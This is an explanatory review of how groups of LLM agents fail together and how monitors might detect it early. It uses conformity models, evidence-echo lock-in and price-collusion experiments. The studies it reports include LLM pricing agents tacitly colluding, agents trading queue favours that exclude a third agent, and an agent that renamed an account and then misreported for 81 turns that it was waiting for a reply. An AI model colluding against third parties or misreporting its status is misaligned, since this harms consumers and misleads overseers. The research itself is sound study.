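# Early detection of misalignment and mutually sustained failure in multi-agent AI systems

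## What early detection is supposed to prevent

Companies and researchers increasingly give work to groups of AI agents. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model (LLM), that pursues a task by choosing messages or actions, such as editing a file, running a program or writing to another agent. A multi-agent system is several agents that exchange messages, share resources or act on the same task. Splitting the work can save time and lets one agent check another, but agents that would each do well alone can also spoil the result together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) warns organisations that a group of safe agents is not guaranteed to be safe. Many designers hope to detect such failures early enough that a correction can still change the outcome.

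Suppose a small firm wants to publish version 2.0 of its accounting program and gives the job to three agents. The coder makes the last changes, the tester runs the tests, and the publisher uploads the finished program and emails the customers. They share a message channel and a status file. One attempt at the job is a run, and the record of its messages and actions is a trace. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) defines a trace as a tuple (A, M, R, S), consisting of the agents with their declared roles, the time-stamped messages, the results that tools return, and the state of the outside world, such as the firm's files. On Wednesday, partway through the run, only the first part of the trace exists. This part is called the prefix, and it is all the evidence available to a monitor, a program or model that watches the run and can raise an alarm.

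Words like "goal" and "belief" are shorthand here for patterns in what the agents write and do. They imply nothing about human-like thought.

### Four conflicts in one release

Suppose a firm tells its coding agent to ship by Friday and its testing agent to let no known defect through. If a defect found on Thursday needs two days' work, the agents can't both meet their goals. Agents can also develop conflicting goals that nobody wrote into their instructions. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) describes two hypothetical customer-service agents, Alice and Bob, that learn on the job. Alice gradually becomes more generous with refunds while Bob comes to favour efficiency, and their recommendations on delayed returns start to contradict each other.

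Agents can share a goal and still hold conflicting beliefs. Suppose the tester passed Tuesday's version, the coder changed one file on Wednesday, and the publisher assumes the pass covers whatever is in the folder now. Each agent is right about everything it has seen, but the firm still ships untested code. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives an exact mathematical condition for this kind of failure. In its studies, varying how the models reasoned did not remove the failures, but assigning an owner to the missing piece of state did. For the firm, the fix could be a line in the status file that records which version the tests covered.

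Roles overlap when the coder and the publisher both treat the version number as theirs and keep overwriting each other's entry. Agents may also use the same word to mean different things. "Ready" may mean to the coder that the program compiles, to the tester that it has passed the tests, and to the publisher that customers may have it. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), in which agents have to solve mazes together from partial views, uses the linguistics term "grounding" for making sure that everyone understands a message the same way. The agents even have to agree on how to refer to a square of the maze.

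*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses "conflict" more narrowly, for agents whose objectives differ, and "miscoordination" for agents that fail to align their behaviour despite a clear, shared objective. The distinction affects how early a problem can be detected. Comparing the agents' instructions before they start could reveal the clash over Friday, and perhaps the overlap in roles, but not the stale test result, which arises only on Wednesday.

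Ambiguous terms also cause trouble for the people who build these systems. *Cooperation as a Black Box* (Nandi and Eliott, 2025) discusses "coordination" and "cooperation". Under one definition it cites, agents coordinate when they manage the dependencies between their activities, and cooperate when they voluntarily enter a relationship to reach a goal of the whole system. Other researchers call agents cooperative if they merely share information, or if a programmer gave them the same reward function, and one older taxonomy treats cooperation as a type of coordination. Harvesting robots that follow fixed paths to avoid each other look cooperative. A farmer who thinks they are cooperating may expect one robot to cover for another that breaks down, but fixed paths don't provide for that.

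Nandi and Eliott call their framework the Misalignment Mosaic. It has four parts: terms that researchers define inconsistently; behaviour that observers can interpret in two ways; "concept-to-code decay", where a property that was clear in the design is lost on the way to working software; and the habit of treating anything labelled "cooperative" as morally good. They want designers to define their terms before anyone writes code. The argument is conceptual and has no experimental support, though *Misalignment Mosaic* (Nandi and Eliott, 2025), on their laboratory's website, reports that they are now trying the framework on a multi-agent testbed. The framework identifies a problem that better monitoring cannot solve. If the firm's engineers never settled what "ready" means, whoever writes the monitor has no standard to put into it.

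### Patterns that agents keep in place

Some errors are one-off. For example, the tester notices the Wednesday change and reruns the tests, and the error goes no further. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes how other errors spread when one agent's output becomes another's input without being checked, as when the publisher copies a false "all tests passed" into the release notes and from the notes into the customer email. Because the influence runs one way, correcting the source and repeating the later steps removes the error, unless one of those steps was irreversible.

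Suppose the publisher writes "tests passed" in the status file because the coder reported "ready". The tester reads the file and skips the full set of tests. The coder takes the tester's silence for approval and reports "ready" after its next change as well, so the publisher renews the entry. Restarting the coder with an empty memory would not help much, because it would read the file and resume the same behaviour. This is co-stabilisation, in which a pattern persists because each agent's behaviour gives the others reason or pressure to continue theirs. It is unintended when nobody designed or wants the result. The word is not an established technical term in AI research, and the phenomenon is not always bad. Agents can maintain a sensible file-naming scheme in the same way, so persistence alone does not indicate a problem.

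The established idea closest to mutually sustained failure is conformity. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina et al., 2026) simulated populations of agents with nine language models and found that individually well-aligned agents could end up in stable misaligned states because each tended to follow the majority. False consensus, a lasting agreement on a wrong claim, is one such state.

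*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes case studies of two systems that failed in different ways. In a pipeline, the later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the evidence they received had any substance. In a group whose members criticised each other's views, pressure to agree led agents to abandon a correct minority view. A check at one handoff might have prevented the first failure. The second arose from the mutual criticism that was already serving as a check.

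An agent can also get stuck by itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The error persisted without any other agent's behaviour sustaining it.

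### How common the trouble is

Much of the later literature relies for the scale of the problem on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks, on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks, and sorted the faults into 14 modes under three headings: system design, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but the tasks differed too much to rank the systems. The six modes under inter-agent misalignment made up about 32% of the faults.

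Six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and derived the failure categories from what they saw. Three annotators then independently labelled small batches, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Labelling the whole collection by hand would have taken far too long, so Cemri and colleagues had an LLM, OpenAI's o1, do it using the definitions and some worked examples. On traces the experts had also labelled, 83% of the failure labels o1 assigned were right, and it found 77% of those the experts had assigned. This accuracy is decent, but the labels for any single trace are still quite noisy.

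The 32% for inter-agent misalignment is apparently a share of labels, not of runs, since the figures for all 14 modes add up to 100. The largest inter-agent mode, at 13.2%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own actions, which could occur in an agent working alone. *ToMAS* (2026) describes the category as agents failing to track one another's roles, knowledge or intentions. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input clearly fit that description, and together they total 2.75%. Failing to ask for clarification, at 6.8%, often fits too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also gives 32.3% for inter-agent misalignment, apparently for its own newer runs, but its rates for individual modes match those of Cemri and colleagues to the decimal, so it is hard to count as independent confirmation.

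The labels also don't establish causes. A fact may be missing because one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or it had dropped out of a model's context, and Cemri and colleagues point out that these cases look alike on the surface. In one of their traces, logins kept failing because a phone agent never passed on the required username format and the supervising agent never asked for it, but a label has to pick one of these two omissions.

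Changing a system and running it again gives better evidence. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, the product chief agent sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive agent too soon. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role instructions so that only the superior agent could end a conversation, and they also refined the checking agent's instructions. The success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, but that is only three more successes on 32 tasks, and the two changes were made together. The sample also includes no models newer than early 2025, and Cemri and colleagues had to leave out closed products such as Manus, which may not give outsiders complete traces.

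### The case for catching it early

In the invented release, the Wednesday change is in the trace two days before any customer receives the program. Biswas and colleagues propose using such intervals for early detection by having agents post summaries of their reasoning to a shared space, where the system compares them. When the system finds that Alice and Bob are diverging, it starts a round in which they agree on a common policy for delayed returns. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also presents its catalogue of communication failures as an aid to early detection. But the first work is a position paper without a trial, and the second draws on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it is unclear how often the same signs appear in discussions that end well.

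The evidence that there is time to intervene is firmer. Wang and colleagues had an LLM, Anthropic's Claude, read 95 failed runs in full and locate the first fault in each. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. For 88 of these runs, human annotators had already marked the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In 37 of the 88, the fault Claude found came before that step.

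While the gap lasts, others build on the mistake. If someone objects on Wednesday, the firm has to run one more round of tests. By Friday, it has to withdraw the upload and rewrite the release notes, and nobody can unsend the email. The strongest argument for early detection is that some actions can't be undone. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) argues on these grounds for a guard that intervenes after an agent chooses an action but before the action is executed. In the case of the agent that was waiting for Alex Turner, rolling back its memory would not have restored the account's original name.

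Checking each agent separately is no substitute for early detection. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the notice that introduced the study by Hammond and colleagues, criticizes developers for testing systems in isolation when those systems will soon interact, and calls for new methods of detecting how and when the risks arise. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly concludes from actual events that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups.

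### Four conditions

Early detection prevents a failure only if a warning sign appears in time, a person or a monitoring system can tell it from normal behaviour, someone acts on it, and the action does more good than harm.

On the first condition, Wang and colleagues found that 72% of their failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure. This is encouraging, but some of that evidence may have appeared just before the failure, when a correction may come too late. Their sample also includes no successful runs, so it provides no evidence on the second condition.

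Early detection is difficult because failure modes also appear in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* looked for the MAST failure mode "incorrect verification" in failed and successful runs. With Gemini-3-Flash, it appeared in 66% of failures and 14% of successes, a large enough difference to be useful. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failures and 50% of successes, so an alarm triggered by this mode would have gone off in half of the successful runs.

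Three measures describe how well a monitor performs. Suppose the firm makes 100 releases, 20 of them heading for failure, and the monitor raises an alarm in 15 of those 20 and in 8 of the 80 sound ones. Recall is the share of failing releases that get an alarm, here 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound releases that get an alarm, here 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 15 out of 23, or about 65%. Precision depends heavily on how common failure is. If only 20 releases in 1,000 are heading for failure, the same monitor raises 98 false alarms and 15 correct ones, and precision drops to 13%. Low precision is most of a problem in online auditing, where the monitor has only the prefix to judge from.

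Agents can have evidence of an error and still not act on it. In 88% of the runs where Wang and colleagues found contrary evidence, no agent acted on it. A deviation was flagged in 31% of all runs, but no response removed the error from the system's state. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) similarly divide the problem into detection, correction and calibration. They placed misaligned agents in four-player teams in a version of the cooking game Overcooked and ran 720 episodes. A team's resilience depended less on detection alone than on whether a single chat message named both the culprit and what was wrong.

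Enthusiasts for monitoring most easily forget the last condition. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) counts supervision triggered on already correct steps as pure waste, and a needless intervention can also turn a good run into a bad one. The recovery rate is the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues, and the disruption rate is the share of succeeding runs that it spoils. Suppose the firm halts a release at every alarm, and that in 100 releases this rescues 6 of the 20 failing ones (30%) and spoils 2 of the 80 sound ones (2.5%), a net gain of four. If only 20 in 1,000 releases were failing, halting them at the same two rates would rescue 6 and spoil about 24.

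## Models of how agents keep each other in a bad state

Researchers have modelled three ways a group of agents can keep itself in a bad state, as the coder, the tester and the publisher did with the false "tests passed" entry. The agents may follow the majority, they may treat each other's conclusions as new evidence, or each agent may be worse off if it alone changes course.

### Conformity

De Marzo and colleagues built the simplest version, in which agents see only each other's opinions. Fifty agents, all running the same language model, each hold one of two opinions. At every step, a program picks one agent at random, lists the opinions of the other 49, and asks the agent which opinion it wants to support. The agent gets no arguments and keeps no memory, even of its own last answer. The program uses random names and reshuffles the list each time so that the agent can't follow a particular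 agent or place in the list. The study covers nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from "gun control" against "gun rights" to "pizza" against "pasta".

A single number, m = (N_A − N_B)/N, describes the state of the group. It is 1 when all N agents support opinion A, −1 when all support B, and 0 when they split evenly. For almost every model and pair, the chance that the chosen agent answers A fits one curve:

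P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, so P runs from 0 to 1. β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority. If β is 0, an agent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the others think. If β is large, even a slim majority nearly decides its answer. The model's own leaning is h, which is positive if the model favours A and works like extra votes. In an evenly split group, an h of 0.1 affects an agent as much as a 55 to 45 majority for A would if h were 0.

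The group stops drifting when the share of agents that hold A equals the chance that the next agent picks A. That share is (1 + m)/2, and setting it equal to P(m) gives

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Physicists use this self-consistent equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field. If agents follow the majority only weakly, or lean strongly to one side on their own, the equation has one solution, on the side the model is biased toward, and every group ends up there. Otherwise it has three solutions. The outer two, one on each side, are stable, and the one between them is the tipping point.

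To find where lock-in becomes impossible, imagine making the leaning h gradually stronger. The tipping point and the stable state on the disfavoured side move towards each other, and at some value of h they merge and vanish. At that value the two sides of the equation have equal slopes, which means β(1 − m²) = 1. The merger therefore happens at a majority of size m* = √(1 − 1/β), and putting this back into the equation gives the boundary:

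h_c = m* − artanh(m*)/β

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. A group can get stuck on the disfavoured side only if β is above 1 and the leaning is weaker than h_c.

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, m* is about 0.707, artanh(m*) is about 0.881, and h_c is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. The leaning of 0.1 is below h_c, so lock-in is possible, even though an agent in an evenly split group picks A about 60% of the time. If 35 of 50 agents hold B, the next agent picks A with a probability of only 23%, less than the 30% who already hold A, so A loses ground. If 27 of the 50 hold B, the next agent picks A with a probability of 52%, more than the current 46%, and the group recovers. The tipping point is about 60% on B. A group that starts above it settles near 96% on B, while a group that starts below it recovers and settles near 99% on A. With h = 0.3, a group would recover even if every agent started on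 B.

These figures describe average behaviour. A group of 50 that starts near the tipping point can end up in either state by chance. A locked group could also escape by chance eventually, but this may take an extremely long time, which is why physicists call such states metastable.

The simulation results largely match the formula. With the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups running Google's Gemma 3 27B always moved to the first opinion from an even split. When 70% of the agents started on the second opinion, some runs ended on the first and some on the second. When 90% did, nearly all runs stayed on the second. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, groups running the same model returned to renewables from every starting point. Groups running the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on the gender pair either.

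De Marzo and colleagues then fitted β and h for each combination and counted how many opinion pairs fell inside the lock-in region. The share was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. As a check, they took 20 random pairs for each model and ran ten simulations of each, starting with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The calculated boundary separated the pairs that stayed stuck from those that recovered.

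Agents that later leave can also push a group into the bad state. In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, joined a group of 50 and pushed it to the disfavoured side of the gender pair. The group stayed there after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. An extended version of the equation gives the number of stubborn agents needed to tip or free a group. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, 15 would tip a healthy group of 50, while six on the favoured side would free a locked one. For some combinations of model and opinion, by the study's estimate, the number needed to tip a group is below 10% of its size.

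This suggests that correcting one agent in a large locked group has no lasting effect, because the agent will read the other 49 votes and change back. The smallest groups in the study had 20 members, so it is less clear whether the same holds for a team of three, like the one in the invented release.

The term "misalignment" also probably does not fit all of these cases. De Marzo and colleagues call a group collectively misaligned if it settles on the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split. By that definition, agents that lean towards cats are misaligned if they settle on dogs. On gun control or the minimum wage, people disagree about which answer an aligned system should give, or whether it should give one at all. The definition treats the model's own leaning as correct, but where that leaning is wrong, settling on the opposite opinion would be an improvement. The 60%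 for Gemma and Gemini therefore measures how often a group's history can override its leaning, and is only weak evidence of how often groups do harm.

The set-up also favours conformity. The agents had only the votes and a slight leaning to go on, and the researchers switched off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in models that offered it. An agent that can check the test results presumably leans much more strongly towards the truth, and a strong enough leaning rules out lock-in. Rewording the prompt also moved some opinion pairs across the boundary. However, larger models tended to follow the majority more than smaller models of the same family, so better models won't necessarily remove the problem. This difference was pronounced in only one of three families. In debate experiments, agents exchange reasons as well as votes.

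### Recycled evidence

Agents can lock themselves into a false belief even if they ignore the majority and weigh every report by the rules of probability. They only need to mistake their own evidence, repeated back to them, for someone else's. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about this in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. The paper is mainly about the loop in which a chatbot learns its users' beliefs and repeats them back, but the theorem covers any group of agents.

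Suppose the coder and the tester are both estimating how many minutes the new version takes to install. Each times one installation a day, with some noise, and reads the other's latest overall estimate and a figure for how much evidence supports it. One timing counts as one unit of evidence. Each agent averages its own timings with the other's estimate, weighting each by its units of evidence. This would be correct if the other's estimate were independent of the agent's own timings.

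On the second day, the coder has two timings of its own and a report from the tester worth one, so it correctly counts three. On the third day, it has three timings of its own and a report worth three, so it counts six. But the tester's report already included the coder's timing from the first day, so the estimate is based on only five different timings. By the tenth day, each agent counts 55 timings, although its estimate is based on only 19. Both agents are far too confident, but their estimates still approach the true value because new timings keep enough weight to correct the old ones.

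If the publisher joins in, each of the three agents reads the other two. The count of evidence goes from 1 to 4, 11 and 26 over the first four days, and by the tenth day it reaches 2,036, based on only 28 timings. The first day's timings have gone round the loop most often, so they make up 15 of the 26 units on the fourth day, and their share never falls below half. In the long run, the second day's timings keep a quarter of the weight and the third day's an eighth. If the first few installations happened to be unusually quick, even thousands more timings won't fully correct the agents' estimate.

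Qiu and colleagues describe such loops with a trust matrix W, whose entry w_ij is how much agent i trusts agent j's report. The entry is 0 if i ignores j, 1 if i takes j's evidence at face value, and between 0 and 1 if i discounts it. An entry above 1 means i trusts j's report more than its own belief. The spectral radius of the matrix is roughly the factor by which old evidence grows each time it goes round the group. It is 1 for the coder and the tester, who take each other at face value, and 2 for all three agents.

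If the spectral radius is below 1, every agent's overall estimate converges to the truth with probability 1. If it is above 1, at least one agent's overall estimate has no chance of converging to the truth. If the matrix is also invertible, as it is for the three agents here, this is true of every agent's estimate. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for an agent's private estimate at this point, which appears to be a mistake, because an average of independent timings always converges.) With only two agents, the spectral radius exceeds 1 only if the product of their weights does, so at least one agent has to trust the other more than itself. In larger groups, much less trust is enough.

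The paper's main example has one language model that learns from all its users and advises them, while the users don't talk to each other. If the model gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁ and each user gives the model's belief a weight of λ₂, lock-in occurs when the number of users times λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1. With 100 users, lock-in occurs if both weights are just over 0.1. A coordinating agent that summarises the reports of 100 workers and sends the summary back to them would be in the same position as the language model.

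The result depends mainly on the assumption that no agent allows for the echo. If the coder and the tester exchanged their raw timings, or labelled which timings went into an estimate, they would avoid the double counting. Real agents may also trust a source less if it keeps agreeing with them, whereas the basic version of the theorem holds trust fixed. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and independent sources of knowledge counteract lock-in, and leave open which effect is stronger.

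They also ran a simulation in which a hundred GPT-4.1 Nano agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised the agents' own statements. On one question, about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two camps and were tightly bunched after 200 rounds. This supports the claim that the loop makes beliefs converge, but it can't show that they converge on a falsehood, because the topics were matters of opinion.

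Testing for falsehood requires a checkable claim and a rule for when the group has settled on it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single claim that is wrong by the standard of the task, such as "the tests covered this version". An agent has adopted the claim if its output implies the claim, or if its conclusion or action depends on the claim. Repeating the claim to reject it doesn't count. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim in round t, and let S(t) be the average over all agents. The group has reached false consensus if S(t) rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds.

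The condition on consecutive rounds distinguishes a settled state from temporary confusion. If the publisher repeats the false test result on Wednesday morning and the tester corrects it at noon, the group never reaches false consensus. Researchers have to choose the threshold and the number of rounds, so rates from different studies may not be comparable. They also have to know already that the claim is false, because firm agreement on a true claim would look the same.

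Xie and colleagues use a contagion model to describe how a false claim spreads through a group of agents. Each time an agent reads a message that relies on the claim, it adopts the claim with some probability, and in each round it may drop the claim again. A small error initially grows if the adoption probability multiplied by the spectral radius of the communication network exceeds the dropping rate. The network is again represented as a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another, and for two agents that read each other, the radius is 1. For groups without a central agent, the best-fitting values were an adoption probability of 0.37 and a dropping rate of 0.025. With these values, even two agents that read each other would be at almost 15 times the threshold.

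A strictly one-way chain has a spectral radius of 0, so an error can't reinforce itself. The error can still travel to the end of the chain and ruin the result. In the fitted model for layered groups, it reached 92% of the agents. A system below the growth condition is therefore not necessarily safe.

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured groups much closer to the threshold. Six agents running different models answered 1,317 quiz questions over five rounds, and each agent read its neighbours' previous answers. Without any defence, the effective reproduction number of false claims was 1.08, where anything above 1 means that they sustain themselves. It was 1.21 in networks where a few agents had most of the connections. Both studies found self-sustaining spread, but their estimates of its strength differ widely. They measured different things, and Xie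 and colleagues planted the falsehood in their controlled experiments, whereas the false claims in Jamshidi's were the models' own errors.

### Incentives

Agents can keep each other in a bad state through mistakes, such as following a wrong majority or counting their own evidence twice. They can also do so when each does exactly what its instructions reward, even though this harms others. The usual example is two sellers that keep prices high.

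Suppose two shops each let an agent set a price every week. While both prices are high, each shop earns 10 a week. If one agent undercuts the other, its shop earns 15 that week. The other agent then cuts its price too, and from then on each shop earns 6. How the choice comes out depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that states how much next week's profit counts compared with this week's. Keeping the high price for ever is worth

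10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good if 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 6δ, which means that δ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. With δ = 0.5, undercutting wins by 21 to 20. With δ = 0.6, the high price wins by 25 to 24.

Two selling agents can keep prices high without either proposing it, because each knows the other would respond to a price cut. This is a clear case of co-stabilisation. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the two sellers may differ in patience, both must clear a patience threshold for the arrangement to hold, so one impatient seller is enough to break it.

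They also work out the threshold when sellers don't always notice a price cut. If the rival notices with probability r, the threshold in the example becomes 5/(5 + 4r). At r = 1 this is again 5/9. If the rival notices only half of all cuts, δ has to be at least 0.71, and if it notices a quarter, at least 0.83. The high price is more stable when the agents can observe each other better. Sharing as much information as possible, which designers of cooperating agents usually want, therefore helps sustain the bad state here.

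Meeting the condition doesn't mean that agents will collude. Two patient sellers are also in a stable state if both charge the competitive price, meaning the price at which neither could gain in a single round by changing its price alone. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory of repeated games describes which outcomes can last but doesn't predict which one a particular learning process will reach. Experiments are needed to find that out.

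*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on collusion between LLM agents. Two agents running GPT-4 sold competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds, plus notes it had written to itself in the previous round. The agents didn't know the demand formula and couldn't send messages. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and never mentioned collusion.

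The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. The first told the agents to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to considerably higher prices, in some runs above the monopoly level, and to profits close to those of a monopoly. The agents with the first prompt also knew that undercutting increases sales, since they said so when asked.

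GPT-4 is now an old model, but a 2026 revision of the paper reports that the results hold with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the same design with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found weaker results. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second, only 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. The replication supports the finding that prompt wording affects prices, but not the finding that both prompts raise them.

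Because high prices could have other causes, Fish and colleagues tested whether a threat of punishment keeps them high. They rewound finished runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices than it had the first time. Each agent also tended to follow the other's cuts and increases for several rounds, as the punishment theory suggests. But only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. The experiment shows that thinking about avoiding a price war raises an agent's prices, but not how much of the overall effect comes from such thoughts.

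Keppo and colleagues tested their theory by changing the sellers. They ran the agents on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and told each one in the prompt how much to value future profit. The table gives the average of ten runs for each group.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
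| Two agents, only one of which sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The directions mostly fit the theory. Short-sighted agents compete, and prices fall when agents differ in patience or access to data. The exception is the row with one short-sighted agent. An agent that cares only about the present can't be deterred by future punishment, so by the theorem this pair should have ended at the competitive price. It didn't, possibly because a seller's best price for today rises when its rival charges more. A patient agent that keeps its own price high could then raise its rival's price too, without threatening punishment.

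The bottom rows also look more reassuring than they should. Keppo and colleagues appear to measure every group against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. Under their demand formula, it is about $1.31 for five sellers, which would put the five agents' average of $1.51 about 15% too high. That would agree better with *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), in which five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce and prices ended 12% to 32% above the competitive level. However, prices among Keppo and colleagues' five sellers never settled, so the group hadn't reached a stable high-price state under either benchmark.

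How a company connects its agent to the market can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues used a harsher market, in which products are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that saw raw price histories, including the rival's prices, and set one price every round kept prices high. In another set-up, agents saw summaries of past results and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds. Pairs of these agents moved towards the competitive price. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the rival's prices.

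When agents with different set-ups met, prices sometimes never stabilized. One agent would set a high price, the other would learn to stay just below it, and the first would occasionally drop its price to win back customers before raising it again. Both prices could stay above cost throughout. A bad pattern can therefore persist while prices keep changing, and a monitor that looks for prices stuck at one level would miss it. Some older pricing algorithms also keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues found that two copies of UCB, a standard learning method that predates language models, stayed close to the highest price allowed.

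Agents that can talk don't always collude more. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three sellers of identical goods could message each other over ten rounds. Each item cost the sellers 10, and the researchers counted a run as collusive if prices kept rising or items kept selling at 15 or more. That happened in one of five runs with a plain prompt, none of five when the prompt advised thinking long-term, and three of five when it also gave the agents a patient personality. With so few runs, chance could account for these differences. The paper's definition of collusion also includes that a seller who undercuts the others would suffer for it, but the researchers measured only the level and trend of prices.

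In a second experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents, A, B and C, queue for one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI models. Each has a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage, and only 20 hours are available at the low rate. An agent that finishes a stage goes to the back of the queue, but it may first move one other agent to the front. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B, and C often returned the favour. When favours were free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all 20 low-rate hours, and B couldn't afford to finish. When each favour cost $80, A and C stopped after one exchange, and the researchers counted fewer such failures.

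In some logs, A described C as an ally. In others, A noted that the move made no difference to its own profit and might unsettle its competitors. B was already next in line, so moving C was the only favour that could change anything. The first move may therefore have been less planned than the result suggests. After that, each favour gave the other agent a reason to return it, and the fee removed that reason.

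### Shared blind spots

Agents that run on the same language model can all make the same error without influencing each other. Suppose the coder and the tester each overlook one defect in ten. If their oversights are independent, both miss a given defect one time in 100. If they run on the same model and overlook the same defects, both miss it one time in ten, and the tester adds nothing. A monitor that looks for disagreement won't detect the error because the agents agree, and restarting them or cutting the links between them won't help. De Marzo and colleagues found some evidence that models share such tendencies. They found that most of their nine models leaned in similar directions across the opinion pairs, and that models from the same family tended to be more alike than models from different developers. They attributed the similarity to overlapping training data and similar alignment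 training. This evidence is indirect because it concerns opinions rather than factual mistakes. It suggests that using another developer's model would make the firm's tester somewhat more independent, but not fully.

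## Whether a group about to fail gives any warning, in theory

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a change of state. Scientists call this critical slowing down, and a monitor could in principle measure it while the system still looks fine. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, reviewed possible signs of it in climate records, ecosystems and the brain activity that precedes epileptic seizures. The conformity model has the same kind of tipping point, so groups of agents that follow the majority should also recover more slowly as they approach it.

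### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Suppose a larger firm has 50 agents, each of which keeps deciding whether to run the full tests (A) or skip them (B). As before, m measures the majority for A, β the strength of conformity, and h the agents' own leaning towards A. In one round, each agent decides once on average. The group's opinion then changes at the rate

dm/dt = tanh[β(m + h)] − m

In a stable state, the two terms on the right cancel. Now move the group slightly away from a stable value of m, by a small amount x. The slope of tanh is one minus its square, and tanh equals m in the stable state, so

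dx/dt ≈ −[1 − β(1 − m²)]x

The disturbance dies away exponentially, and the expression in square brackets is the recovery speed.

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the group settles at m = 0.973, with about 49 of the 50 agents running the tests. The recovery speed is 0.89, so half of any disturbance is gone after 0.8 rounds. Suppose h then slowly falls because complaints about how long the tests take fill the shared channel. When h reaches −0.25, m is 0.80 and 45 agents still run the tests, but the recovery speed is only 0.28, so half of a disturbance takes 2.5 rounds to disappear. At h = −0.27, m is 0.707 and the recovery speed is zero. The stable state disappears, so the group moves to skipping the tests.

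A monitor doesn't have to disturb the group to notice this, because chance does so all the time. Scheffer and colleagues describe the deviation y from the stable state at one observation and the next as

yₙ₊₁ = αyₙ + σεₙ, with α = e^(−λΔt)

Here λ is the recovery speed, Δt is the time between observations, ε is a random shock and σ is the typical size of the shocks. The autocorrelation α measures how closely each observation resembles the one before. The variance of y is σ²/(1 − α²). As λ approaches zero, α approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. With one observation per round, α rises from 0.41 to 0.76 in the example.

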